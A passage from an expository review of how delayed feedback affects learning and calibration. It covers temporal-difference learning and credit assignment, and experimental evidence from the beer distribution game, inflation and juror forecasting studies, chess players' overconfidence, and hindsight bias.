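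| Delay (periods) | Combinations to learn | Periods to settle | Found the best strategy | Found it with heavy exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 64 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 27 | 97 | 30% | 97% |
| 4 | 243 | 870 | 2.5% | 96% |
| 6 | 2,187 | 9,065 | 1.3% | 84% |

Each extra period of delay multiplied the learning time by about 2.8, close to the threefold growth in the number of combinations. Most organisations settled on a mediocre cycle of actions. Investment earns nothing until the organisation completes the sequence, so the early steps look worthless and it tends to abandon them.

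Heavy exploration largely solved this problem, so the feedback did contain the information needed to find the best strategy. But the exploring organisations needed 24,000 periods at the longest delay. They also had to spend more than half of that time choosing actions that seemed bad, which few real organisations could sustain.

The payoffs might also change before the organisation has finished learning. Rahmandad changed them halfway through another set of simulations, which had a delay of four periods. Fewer than 1% of organisations were using the best strategy by the end, and making them explore again did not help. They kept choosing the wrong actions because of what they had learned in the old environment, much as in Hogarth's account of wicked learning environments.

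### Sharing one outcome among many steps

*Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* traces the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and illustrates it with chess, where a player learns only at the end whether the game is won or lost. In addition to delay, Pignatelli (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discusses the difficulties posed by actions that have no influence on the result and by different sequences of actions that lead to the same position.

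The simplest solution is to give every step the same outcome. After a win, the player raises the estimated chance of winning from every position in the game, and after a loss lowers all of them. Over many games, good positions will precede more wins than bad ones. If *V*(*s*) is the estimated chance of success in situation *s*, *z* is the final outcome (1 or 0) and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, the update is

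*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*z* − *V*(*s*)].

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed an alternative that compares each estimate with the next one. If *s*′ is the next situation, the update is

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

In Sutton's example, a weather forecaster predicts on Monday a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. With a learning rate of 0.1, temporal-difference (TD) learning raises the estimate for days like Monday to 52.5% on Tuesday. A forecaster who learns from final outcomes waits until Saturday, then moves the estimate to 55% if it rains or 45% if it doesn't. At the last step, the outcome *z* replaces the next estimate, *V*(*s*′), in the TD update.

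The table follows both methods through a three-step task that succeeds every time. Every estimate starts at 0.50 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Successful attempts | Final outcomes, every step | TD, step 1 | TD, step 2 | TD, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

With TD learning, the effect of a success on the estimates moves back only one step per attempt. In a task of 100 steps, the estimate for the first step would not change until the hundredth attempt.

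TD learning has an advantage when luck affects the outcome. In another of Sutton's examples, a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. A new position leads to it, and the player then happens to win. Learning from the final outcome treats the new position as a winning one, while TD learning gives it a 10% chance of winning. The TD estimate is better because it ignores the later luck.

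### Bias and variance

Learning from final outcomes has high variance, so chance has a large effect on the estimates. In Sutton's game, the result after the new position is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around the true chance of 0.1. TD learning has less variance but can be biased, because it carries over any error in the later estimate. If the player wrongly believed that the known position won 30% of the time, TD learning would move the estimate for the new position towards 30% too. After only three games, an average of the final results would typically be closer to the truth, with an error of about 17 percentage points instead of 20.

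TD learning can also fail if the current situation leaves out something important from the past. Sutton supposes that the known position usually leads to a loss but always leads to a win when reached from the new position. TD learning would still rate the new position as bad, because its estimate for the known position averages over all the ways of reaching it.

A compromise called an eligibility trace lets each new piece of information change several earlier estimates, with less effect on older ones. An estimate made *k* steps earlier receives a fraction λᵏ of the correction. Setting λ to 0 gives the TD rule above, and setting it to 1 gives learning from final outcomes. In the three-step task with λ = 0.5, the first success would immediately raise all three estimates, to 0.56, 0.63 and 0.75.

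Sutton tested these methods on a random walk. A walker starts in the middle of a row of seven squares and moves left or right with equal chance until it reaches one end. The learner estimates, for each square, the chance that the walk will finish on the right. Each learner saw ten walks, and Sutton repeated the experiment with 100 different sets. When the learner could study the same ten walks repeatedly, pure TD learning was the most accurate. After a single pass, the best λ was about 0.3. Learning from final outcomes was the least accurate in both cases.

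### A value estimate is a forecast

In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and reward, the value of a situation is the total reward the system can expect from there on. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end of the task, the value is the probability of success. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, connect this value to the Brier score by scoring the estimated probability of success at each step against the final outcome. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the best estimate at each step is the true probability of success given everything observed so far, which is the value.

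An estimated value of 0.8 is therefore a forecast that 80% of attempts will succeed from that point. If only 60% do, the estimate is overconfident, however well it ranks good situations above bad ones. Confidence in a single action is a different quantity. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has not yet picked anything up. A model that learned from people who opened and closed the empty gripper at random may assign low confidence to both actions, although the choice does not affect whether the task succeeds.

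*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a calibration error that compares each estimated value with the reward at the next step plus the estimated value after it. Across all situations with an estimated value of 0.7, that sum should average 0.7. (The full definition gives later rewards less weight.) Adjusting the estimates can remove systematic errors, but an adjustment based only on the estimate can't separate two situations that both have a value of 0.7.

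Temporal-difference (TD) learning checks estimates against later estimates, so a ten-year forecaster could learn from weekly changes in the forecasts before the outcome arrives. But forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 90% chance every week for ten years, and only 60% of them happen. For each event, 519 of the 520 weekly comparisons are between identical forecasts and show no error. The last compares the forecast with the outcome, and its error averages 30 percentage points across events, so the average over all comparisons is only about 0.06 points. TD learning can use interim information, but it still depends on final outcomes to keep its estimates accurate.

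The evidence on which method produces better calibrated estimates is mixed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that TD training gave lower Brier scores than training on final outcomes for several robot-control models, though a Brier score also reflects discrimination. *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023) found that TD training worsened calibration, with errors of up to nine percentage points, in models that predicted, word by word, how positive or negative a sentence would turn out to be. One possible reason is that final outcomes were plentiful, with a million sentences just for checking calibration, so reducing the noise in them mattered less than avoiding bias.

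TD learning can also reinforce a model's mistakes. If the model has memorised quirks of its training data, its estimates for later steps in that data contain those quirks, and training on these estimates passes the quirks back to earlier steps. *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) proposes splitting the data in two and using a model trained on one half to supply the later-step estimates for the other.

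### Moving the reward closer to its cause

Another approach is to change when the learner receives the reward. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps before the reward. When a learner uses final outcomes instead, the number of situations affected by a delayed reward can also grow exponentially.

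One method trains a model on completed attempts to predict the final result at every step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of success is 50% after the first step, 50% after the second, 90% after the third and 100% at the end, the third step receives 0.4. The total reward stays the same, so the best strategy does too, but the learner gets credit as soon as it takes the important step.

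*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler method that divides the final reward equally among all steps. If a successful 50-step attempt earns a reward of 1, each step receives 0.02, whether or not it helped. Over many attempts, useful steps will still receive more reward on average than useless ones.

Both methods need finished attempts, so they don't shorten the wait for the first outcomes. Rewards for intermediate steps can also mislead. In simulations from *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, a learner searches a maze for a treasure, sometimes with clues about the right choice at certain points. Many clues helped, but learners with only a few could do worse than learners with none, because those with a few overvalued routes that led to a clue and neglected better routes to the treasure.

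### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and any failure ruins the whole attempt. The attempt then succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. An agent that believes its success rate is 99.5% per step expects to succeed 61% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point per step becomes an error of 24 points for the whole task.

| Steps | True chance of success | Believed chance | Overconfidence (points) |
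|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 24.0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 |

The gap is largest at about 140 steps, then shrinks as both probabilities approach zero. Longer tasks therefore don't always produce worse calibration, even when the error per step stays the same.

An observer needs far fewer whole attempts than single steps to detect this error. To get a standard error half the size of the gap, the observer would need about 1,600 separately scored steps but only 16 complete attempts of 100 steps each. The complete attempts would show that the agent was overconfident, but not which steps were at fault.

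The same arithmetic applies to risks that accumulate over time. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

A yearly risk of 1% compounds to 22% over 25 years, and a yearly risk of 2% compounds to 40%. A forecaster who mistakes one for the other is off by 1 percentage point on a one-year question and by 18 points on a 25-year question, even if they know as much about the distant future as about next year. Underestimating the yearly risk also makes the forecaster too confident that nothing will happen.

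These formulas assume that steps or years are independent. Suppose the 100 steps come in 20 groups of five, and all five steps in a group succeed or fail together. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the whole attempt succeeds 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. An agent that multiplied the correct probabilities for all 100 steps would estimate 37% and be severely underconfident.

Mishra's cricket model shows how dependence can distort real forecasts. It estimates the chance of each possible result of the next ball, then works backwards from the end of the match to get the chance of winning in every situation. The single-ball estimates had a total error of at most two percentage points across the possible results at every required scoring rate. But teams given an 18% chance of winning won 29% of the time, and the model's high forecasts were too high.

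Mishra attributes this overconfidence to streaks. Scoring tends to stay high or low for three to five balls, so total scores vary more than they would if each ball were independent, and more teams recover from bad positions. When Mishra added realistic streaks to a simulation, the calibration error shrank by 26%. Mishra ruled out several other causes but did not directly demonstrate what causes most of the error.

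The average forecast for the batting team also rose by about 0.05 percentage points per ball, when it should not have changed. This rise is too small to notice on a single ball, but it adds up to more than five percentage points over a typical chase. A much simpler model, fitted directly to match results using only the required scoring rate, had an ECE of 0.08 on later seasons, against 0.13 for the best version of the ball-by-ball model. In this case, learning from a limited number of final outcomes gave better calibration than combining many accurate short-range estimates.

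### Calendar time and the number of steps

A task of 100 independent steps that must all succeed, each with a 99% chance, succeeds 37% of the time whether a step takes a second or a month. Credit assignment also gets harder as the number of steps that could have caused the result grows, however long each step takes. Detecting a calibration error requires the same number of outcomes for fast and slow forecasts, but the outcomes of slow forecasts take longer to collect.

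The effect of misjudging a delay depends on how often the learner acts before the result arrives. During a six-month delay, a manager who changes plans every month makes six decisions, while one who changes them once a year makes none. The yearly planner is less likely to credit a result to the wrong decision, but has fewer chances to experiment.

*Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* gives drug development, which takes ten years on average from conception to market, as an example of a long sequence of decisions with a late result. A chess program also makes many decisions before it gets a result, and it has to work out which ones mattered. But it can play thousands of games in a day, so it doesn't need years to collect enough outcomes to check its confidence.

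## Experiments on learning with delayed feedback

Rahmandad and colleagues' simulated managers went wrong when they misjudged a delay, and people make similar mistakes in laboratory games. Most experiments with delays measure profits, costs or correct answers, but not confidence. Experiments that do measure confidence usually compare feedback with no feedback, rather than early feedback with late feedback. The evidence about delay and the evidence about calibration therefore come mostly from different studies.

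### Orders that players forget

The best-known of these games is the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill their customer's orders from stock and order more beer, which takes at least four weeks to arrive. They pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case they owe a customer.

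Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. Consumer demand rose from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stayed there. Yet the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, about 15 weeks after the rise. Players' backlogs reached 35 cases on average, and their stocks later reached 40. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information with well-chosen settings.

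The players' main mistake was to overlook beer they had already ordered. Sterman compares it to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. Judging by a formula fitted to each player's orders, players took account of only 34% of the beer on its way to them, on average. The table shows the effect on a player who is ten cases short, tries to make up the whole shortage every week, and gets no extra beer for four weeks.

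| Week | Extra cases ordered, counting all beer on order | Counting 34% of it | Counting none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 23.8 | 40 |

Most players blamed outside events for the swings that their own orders had caused. A player who blames the swings on fickle consumers has no reason to order differently next time, and so learns the wrong lesson even after seeing the results.

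Sterman didn't run a version of the game without delays, so the experiment can't show how much of the cost came from the delays. The players also couldn't talk to each other, and only the retailer saw consumer demand. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), Sterman removed the other players and had one person order capital equipment for a whole simulated economy, in periods that each represented two years. People again underestimated the time lag and overlooked their earlier orders.

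In Diehl's (1989) *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, people adjusted a firm's production over 30 periods, and their production affected sales either immediately or after two or four periods. The length of the delay made no measurable difference to their costs, but only nine people finished the experiment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Diehl also told participants how long each delay would be, and the simulated managers who knew their delay learned well too. In a later study of this kind of task, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) found that longer delays worsened performance.

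Practice helps, at least when people can repeat the same task. In two experiments by Fu and Gonzalez, players of the beer game improved significantly over repeated games. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people repeatedly managed a new product in a simulated market. Their average performance improved, but practice did not reduce the extra harm done by more complex feedback. Laboratory players can go through the same delay many times in an afternoon, which few real managers can do.

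The content of feedback also matters. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* describes an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback, which explains how the parts of a task are related, did best, followed by those who received guidance before they began. Cognitive feedback doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, so it could help people whose results arrive late.

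### Delays that favour quick returns

A delay can also affect which strategy people choose. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, an early report of one experiment, describes a simulated service firm with two good strategies. The "low road" keeps wages low and jobs simple, which raises profits quickly. The "high road" pays more and gives workers more complex jobs, which costs money at first but is eventually 50% more profitable.

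The researchers recruited 859 people online, and 249 of them passed a strict test of attention and understanding and completed the experiment. Each person was randomly assigned to short or long delays and to steady or noisy results. They set pay and job design for 24 simulated quarters, did this four times, and then chose the strategy they thought would be best in the long run.

Long delays moved people's final choices towards the low road and lowered the profits those choices would earn. When results were steady, long delays reduced profits by an estimated 3,400 units, with a standard error of about 1,000. Noise reduced profits by about 1,600 units when delays were short but only about 200 when they were long. Delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together explained just 7% of the variation in profits, so people facing the same delay still chose very different strategies.

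*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* compares members of the public with experienced managers in two experiments. Long delays drew both groups towards strategies with quick returns. Delay and uncertainty could also make people stick with the strategy they had favoured from the start. Managers were more confident in their initial views and did worse than the public when those views did not fit the task.

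This is some of the closest experimental evidence that late feedback preserves unjustified confidence, but it is indirect because the experiments measured strategies and profits, not stated probabilities. A manager can stick with a strategy while giving it only a 40% chance of being the best, if every alternative seems worse.

### Delays of a few seconds

Some kinds of learning suffer from delays much shorter than those in business or politics. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, taught people to sort simple images into categories. Some categories followed a rule that people could put into words, such as one based on a single feature. Others required combining two features in a way that is hard to describe. People received feedback immediately or up to ten seconds later.

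The delay did not affect learning of the categories with a simple rule, but it made people less accurate on the other categories, apparently because more people resorted to simple verbal rules that didn't fit.

In *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans*, Foerde and Shohamy (2011) found that people with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts a brain region called the striatum, had trouble learning associations from immediate feedback but not from feedback that came a few seconds later. In healthy people, immediate feedback activated the striatum, and delayed feedback activated the hippocampus, which is important for remembering particular events. Healthy people also remembered the events better when feedback was delayed.

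A delay of seconds can therefore change how people learn without preventing them from learning. These studies don't test delays of months, but they suggest a problem for forecasters who wait that long for results. Learning to sense when 80% confidence is too high may be more like learning the categories that are hard to describe than learning those with a simple rule. If so, these forecasters will have trouble developing that sense through practice alone and will have to work it out deliberately, from memory or written records.

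### When later feedback works better

People sometimes learn more from delayed feedback. Mullet, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences to receive feedback immediately*, tested this in a university engineering course. Students received feedback on their homework either straight after the deadline or a week later. Those who received it a week later did better on later exam problems, although students preferred immediate feedback.

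Experiments on movement skills have produced similar results. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, review a 1989 experiment in which people learned about their errors either after every attempt or in summaries after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Those who waited for a summary made larger errors during training but smaller ones in a later test without feedback. One explanation is that people put more effort into a task when they get less help, and remember more as a result.

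These findings don't contradict the harm from delay in the beer game, where players have to work out which of their earlier actions produced a result. Engineering students don't have to do this, because they see the problem and the correct solution together when they get their homework back. A week's wait also spreads their study over a longer period, which generally helps people remember what they learned.

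In the beer game, players aren't told which order a delivery came from, and they have placed several more orders by the time it arrives. They therefore have to solve a credit assignment problem that the students don't face.

Forecasting combines features of both. When a question is settled, a forecaster with good records knows which forecast the answer belongs to, however late it comes. But the answer itself is of little further use. Nobody will ask again whether India will test a nuclear weapon by 1998, whereas a student may meet the same type of equation again. It takes many answers to show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

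### Outcome feedback and overconfidence

An experiment on inflation forecasting gives some evidence that feedback can lower unjustified confidence. Niu and Harvey showed people ten years of a country's inflation figures and asked them to forecast the next year's figure and state how likely their forecast was to fall within 20% of the true one. Participants did this for 20 unnamed countries. One group saw the true figure immediately after each of the first ten forecasts, and nobody saw it for the last ten.

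In the first experiment, with 87 people, feedback mainly stopped overconfidence from growing. People without feedback raised their average confidence from 56% to 60% as they went on, although their accuracy did not improve. Niu and Harvey suggest that these participants expected to get better with experience. People with feedback stayed at about 48%, even after the feedback stopped.

They were still far from calibrated, since only about a quarter of their forecasts fell within the range. Their average Brier score on the last ten countries was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50% or the score of about 0.19 by always saying 25%.

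In the second experiment, 388 people received feedback ten times, five times, twice or not at all. Across all amounts, feedback reduced overconfidence by four or five percentage points, and receiving it twice worked as well as receiving it ten times. This is surprising, because two outcomes provide very little information about calibration. If confidence is 55% and the true success rate is 25%, it takes about eight outcomes for the standard error of the observed success rate to fall to half the gap between them. People may simply have become more cautious after seeing how far off a forecast was.

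That suggests a few outcomes can reduce a large error, which is encouraging for judges whose results arrive slowly. A few outcomes are less likely to reduce errors of ten points, which are too small to notice in one or two results.

People also did not learn from feedback which countries were hard to forecast. They were more overconfident about the harder countries, and feedback reduced their overconfidence by about the same amount for hard and easy ones. They became less confident overall but no better at telling which forecasts were likely to succeed.

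Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, gave people more feedback but found that they improved less. Participants played lawyers and guessed whether potential jurors supported letting terminally ill patients end their own lives. The jurors were real people who had answered a national survey, and participants knew five facts about each one, such as age and how often they attended religious services.

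In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors, and half of the students learned the right answer after each judgment. All of them then judged another 60 jurors without feedback. Some students could also consult a statistical equation that was right about three quarters of the time. The table compares overconfidence in the first inflation experiment and in the final 60 juror judgments.

| Judgments | Without feedback (points) | With feedback (points) |
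|---|---|---|
| Inflation, first ten countries | 29 | 24 |
| Inflation, last ten countries | 38 | 24 |
| Jurors, no equation available | 15 | 13 |
| Jurors, equation available | 12 | 11 |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. In the juror experiment, feedback reduced overconfidence by an average of 1.5 points, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published statistics, from an increase of about 2 points to a reduction of about 5. That range can't rule out an improvement as large as the one in the second inflation experiment.

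But it does show that plentiful feedback doesn't guarantee calibration. After 120 judgments, the standard error of a student's success rate is only about four percentage points. A student who was 15 points overconfident and kept a tally would have had strong evidence of the error.

Some of the students did notice that they had often been wrong. After the test, those with access to the equation estimated how often they had been right when they agreed with it. The average estimate was 77% among those who had received no feedback earlier and 66% among those who had. So feedback lowered students' view of their overall record, but not their confidence in individual judgments. This problem differs from a shortage of outcomes, and faster feedback alone wouldn't fix it.

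After the first 120 judgments in Sieck and Arkes's second experiment, some of the 148 participants saw a bar chart of their average confidence and their success rate. Later overconfidence averaged about 6 points with the chart and 7 without, which was not a significant difference.

In the third experiment, with 75 students, one group also had to recall both numbers and work out how far and in which direction to adjust their confidence. Their overconfidence was 6 points, compared with 10 in the other group. The two groups were equally confident, but the first consulted the equation more often and so made more accurate judgments. In a separate check without the equation, the exercise lowered average confidence from 75% to 71%. The success rate was 58%, so most of the overconfidence remained.

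Older experiments suggest that feedback works better when the questions resemble each other. In one that Niu and Harvey review, Swedish participants judged which of two causes of death was more common. Their initial overconfidence disappeared only when they received feedback. Feedback usually had no effect on confidence in answers to general-knowledge questions on unrelated subjects, perhaps because people can learn little about one subject from a mistake about another. The juror experiment doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since its questions were all of the same kind.

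The size and visibility of the errors may also matter. An inflation forecaster who predicts 2% and learns that inflation was 0.5% can see that the forecast was far off. A lawyer who misjudges a juror learns only that the judgment was wrong, and was right about most of the other jurors. Forecasts of whether an event will happen are more like the juror judgments in this respect.

### Chess players after years of results

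Tournament chess players get better feedback about their ability than almost anyone. They know the result as soon as a game ends, and the Elo system turns their results into a public rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score against the other.

*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. On average, they put their true ability 89 rating points above their actual rating. In effect, they expected to score about 63% of the available game points against opponents with the same rating as themselves.

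Lag in the ratings can't explain most of the gap between the players' claimed and actual ratings. A rating can lag behind an improving player's ability, which would make it a form of delayed feedback and mean that the player's claim could be right. But within a year, only 11.3% of the overconfident players reached the rating they had claimed.

Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while top-rated players were about right. Chance may exaggerate this contrast, because after a run of bad luck, players have ratings below their true ability and are right to think they are better than their ratings. Strong players may also judge their own play more accurately, or players who judge themselves accurately may be more likely to become strong.

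The survey measured players' beliefs about their own ability, and players who overrate themselves could still make calibrated forecasts of other people's games. But the same optimism does affect players' forecasts of their own results. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked chess and poker players to predict their results in real tournaments, and the players expected to do better than they did. According to *Unskilled and optimistic*, the weaker players in that study were again more overconfident.

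In bridge, by contrast, a 1987 study cited by Sieck and Arkes found that experts were extremely well calibrated when they estimated their chance of making the contract, which means winning the number of tricks their side has promised. Less experienced players were overconfident. Bridge players have to judge this chance in hand after hand, and they learn within minutes whether they made the contract. Chess players get a result just as reliably, but nothing in the game requires them to estimate their chance of winning first. The comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, though, because experts differ from less experienced players in talent as well as practice.

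Selective memory may help overconfidence persist. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who competed repeatedly for rewards and learned how they had done each time. The managers were overconfident about their future results and remembered their past results as better than they had been. The two errors tended to occur in the same managers. A manager who misremembers in this way could get accurate, timely feedback and still lack an accurate memory of it to learn from.

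Fast feedback is therefore not enough to ensure calibration. It may still help, since chess players and managers might be even more overconfident if they had to wait years for their results.

### A direct test of delay and calibration

A direct test would randomly assign people to receive the same outcomes early or late, ask everyone for probabilities, and compare their calibration on new questions. None of these experiments did all three. The link between late feedback and poor calibration is inferred from studies showing that delay harms decisions and others showing that feedback sometimes reduces overconfidence.

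In a football experiment from 1992, which Niu and Harvey also review, people waited a realistic time for feedback. Over four weekly sessions, they predicted the winners of 55 US college games and stated their confidence. At the start of the next session, they saw their predictions beside the scores. Their overconfidence fell over the four weeks, but their Brier scores and another measure of calibration got worse. Everyone in this part of the study waited about a week, and no group went without feedback, so the results can't separate the effect of late feedback from that of practice or changes in the games.

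The missing experiment would not need to be large. In the juror study, overconfidence had a standard deviation of about 11 points across people. If late feedback left people 5 points more overconfident than early feedback, an experiment with a similar spread would need about 75 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

To test delay alone, the immediate-feedback and delayed-feedback groups would need to have seen the same number of outcomes before the final questions. Researchers would also have to decide whether to show people their original probabilities, because delay may impair learning only when people have forgotten how confident they were.

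### Confidence as the result approaches

Waiting for a result can change confidence even when people learn nothing new. Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec (1993), in *Effect of temporal perspective on subjective confidence*, found that students were more confident about an exam when asked on the first day of class than when asked on the day they took it. People were also more confident about laboratory tasks they expected to do later than about ones they were about to begin.

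Students learn about the course and how well prepared they are during a term, so they may have good reason to lose some confidence before an exam. This explanation works less well for the laboratory tasks. Gilovich and colleagues suggest that people feel more accountable for their predictions when the test is close.

Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez (1996), in *Abandoning Unrealistic Optimism*, tracked students' estimates of their exam scores before and after the exam. The students were too optimistic a month before the exam, more realistic just after it, and too pessimistic moments before they received their scores. After the exam they could no longer change the result, but their estimates kept falling. People may lower their expectations to prepare themselves for bad news.

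The students' average error changed direction even though the scores they were estimating stayed the same. A researcher who had asked only once could have found the students optimistic, realistic or pessimistic, depending on the day. Confidence measured at different horizons can therefore differ because of how people feel about an approaching result, even when what they know is the same.

In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, confidence and accuracy both rose as the closing date approached. Those forecasters were predicting world events and received new information every day, whereas the students were predicting their own performance, where a bad result would be more painful. Falling confidence before a test is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of elections or inflation, but more relevant to people estimating whether their own project will succeed. They may be most confident when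 they commit to the project, which is when their confidence most affects what they do.

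## Hindsight bias and the memory of past confidence

Once people know an outcome, they tend to see it as having been more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and combined with a long wait it could keep a forecaster miscalibrated indefinitely. Suppose a forecaster gives a coup a 30% chance within five years, and it happens in the fourth. By then the forecaster has forgotten the number and, knowing about the coup, guesses that it was 50%. Because the coup happened, a 30% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 and a 50% forecast has a score of 0.25, so the error looks about half as bad as it was. The forecaster sees little to correct and makes the next forecast the same way.

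Psychologists have good evidence that learning an outcome distorts how people reconstruct the probability they originally gave it. They have much less evidence that a longer wait makes this distortion worse, or that the distortion makes people more confident the next time.

### Judging a war after learning who won

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) reports the best-known experiments. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read a sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as fact. Different groups were given different outcomes, so most of these sentences were false.

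Students who read the account without its outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those also told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several classes of students. In all 24, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Proportionally, the increase was largest for outcomes that the uninformed students had considered unlikely.

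Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

People who know an outcome can reasonably assign it a higher probability, because an outcome is evidence about the situation that led to it. In a second experiment, which is a better test of bias, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, participants also overestimated what people unaware of the outcome had known.

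Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.42. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reviewed 122 studies and called the effect small, but their correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews largely agree. Both found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, so the average may overstate the bias for forecasts of real events.

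FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are weak grounds for doubting that the bias exists, but they are a reason for caution about the size of the effect, especially since journals tend to favour positive results and only 12 of the 95 studies in the 2004 review were unpublished.

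### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's trips

The students who read about the Gurkhas had made no forecasts, so that study could not test whether people misremember their own. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their original probabilities, and then to say which outcomes had happened.

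For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had, leaving out students whose errors were evenly split. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, which could easily be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that news of an event makes more of an impression than the absence of news.

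The table shows typical remembered forecasts, calculated from the straight lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data.

| Original forecast | Remembered, if the event seemed to have happened | Remembered, if it seemed not to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 40% | 69% | 32% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

The lines are rough, because some of the points behind them come from five or fewer answers, but they give an idea of how much error a distorted memory could hide. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance and 20% of them happen. By these lines, the forecaster would remember an average forecast of 22% and see almost no error. If the forecaster gives events an 80% chance and 70% happen, the remembered average would be 76%. The forecaster would then appear overconfident by 6 points instead of 10, with a Brier score of 0.12 instead of 0.22.

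By the students' own account of what happened, 10% of the events they had considered impossible took place, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened, so they remembered hardly any big surprises from the trips.

People also misremember how confident they were about facts, which involve no future event. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe a 1977 experiment in which people answered questions such as whether the story of Aladdin came from Persia or China. After learning the correct answers, they remembered having been closer to them than they were.

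### Does a longer wait make the bias worse?

If late feedback harms calibration by distorting people's memory of their forecasts, hindsight bias should grow with the time between forecast and recall. Fischhoff and Beyth found some sign of this. When students recalled their forecasts for events they believed had happened, 67% showed the bias after two weeks and 84% after several months.

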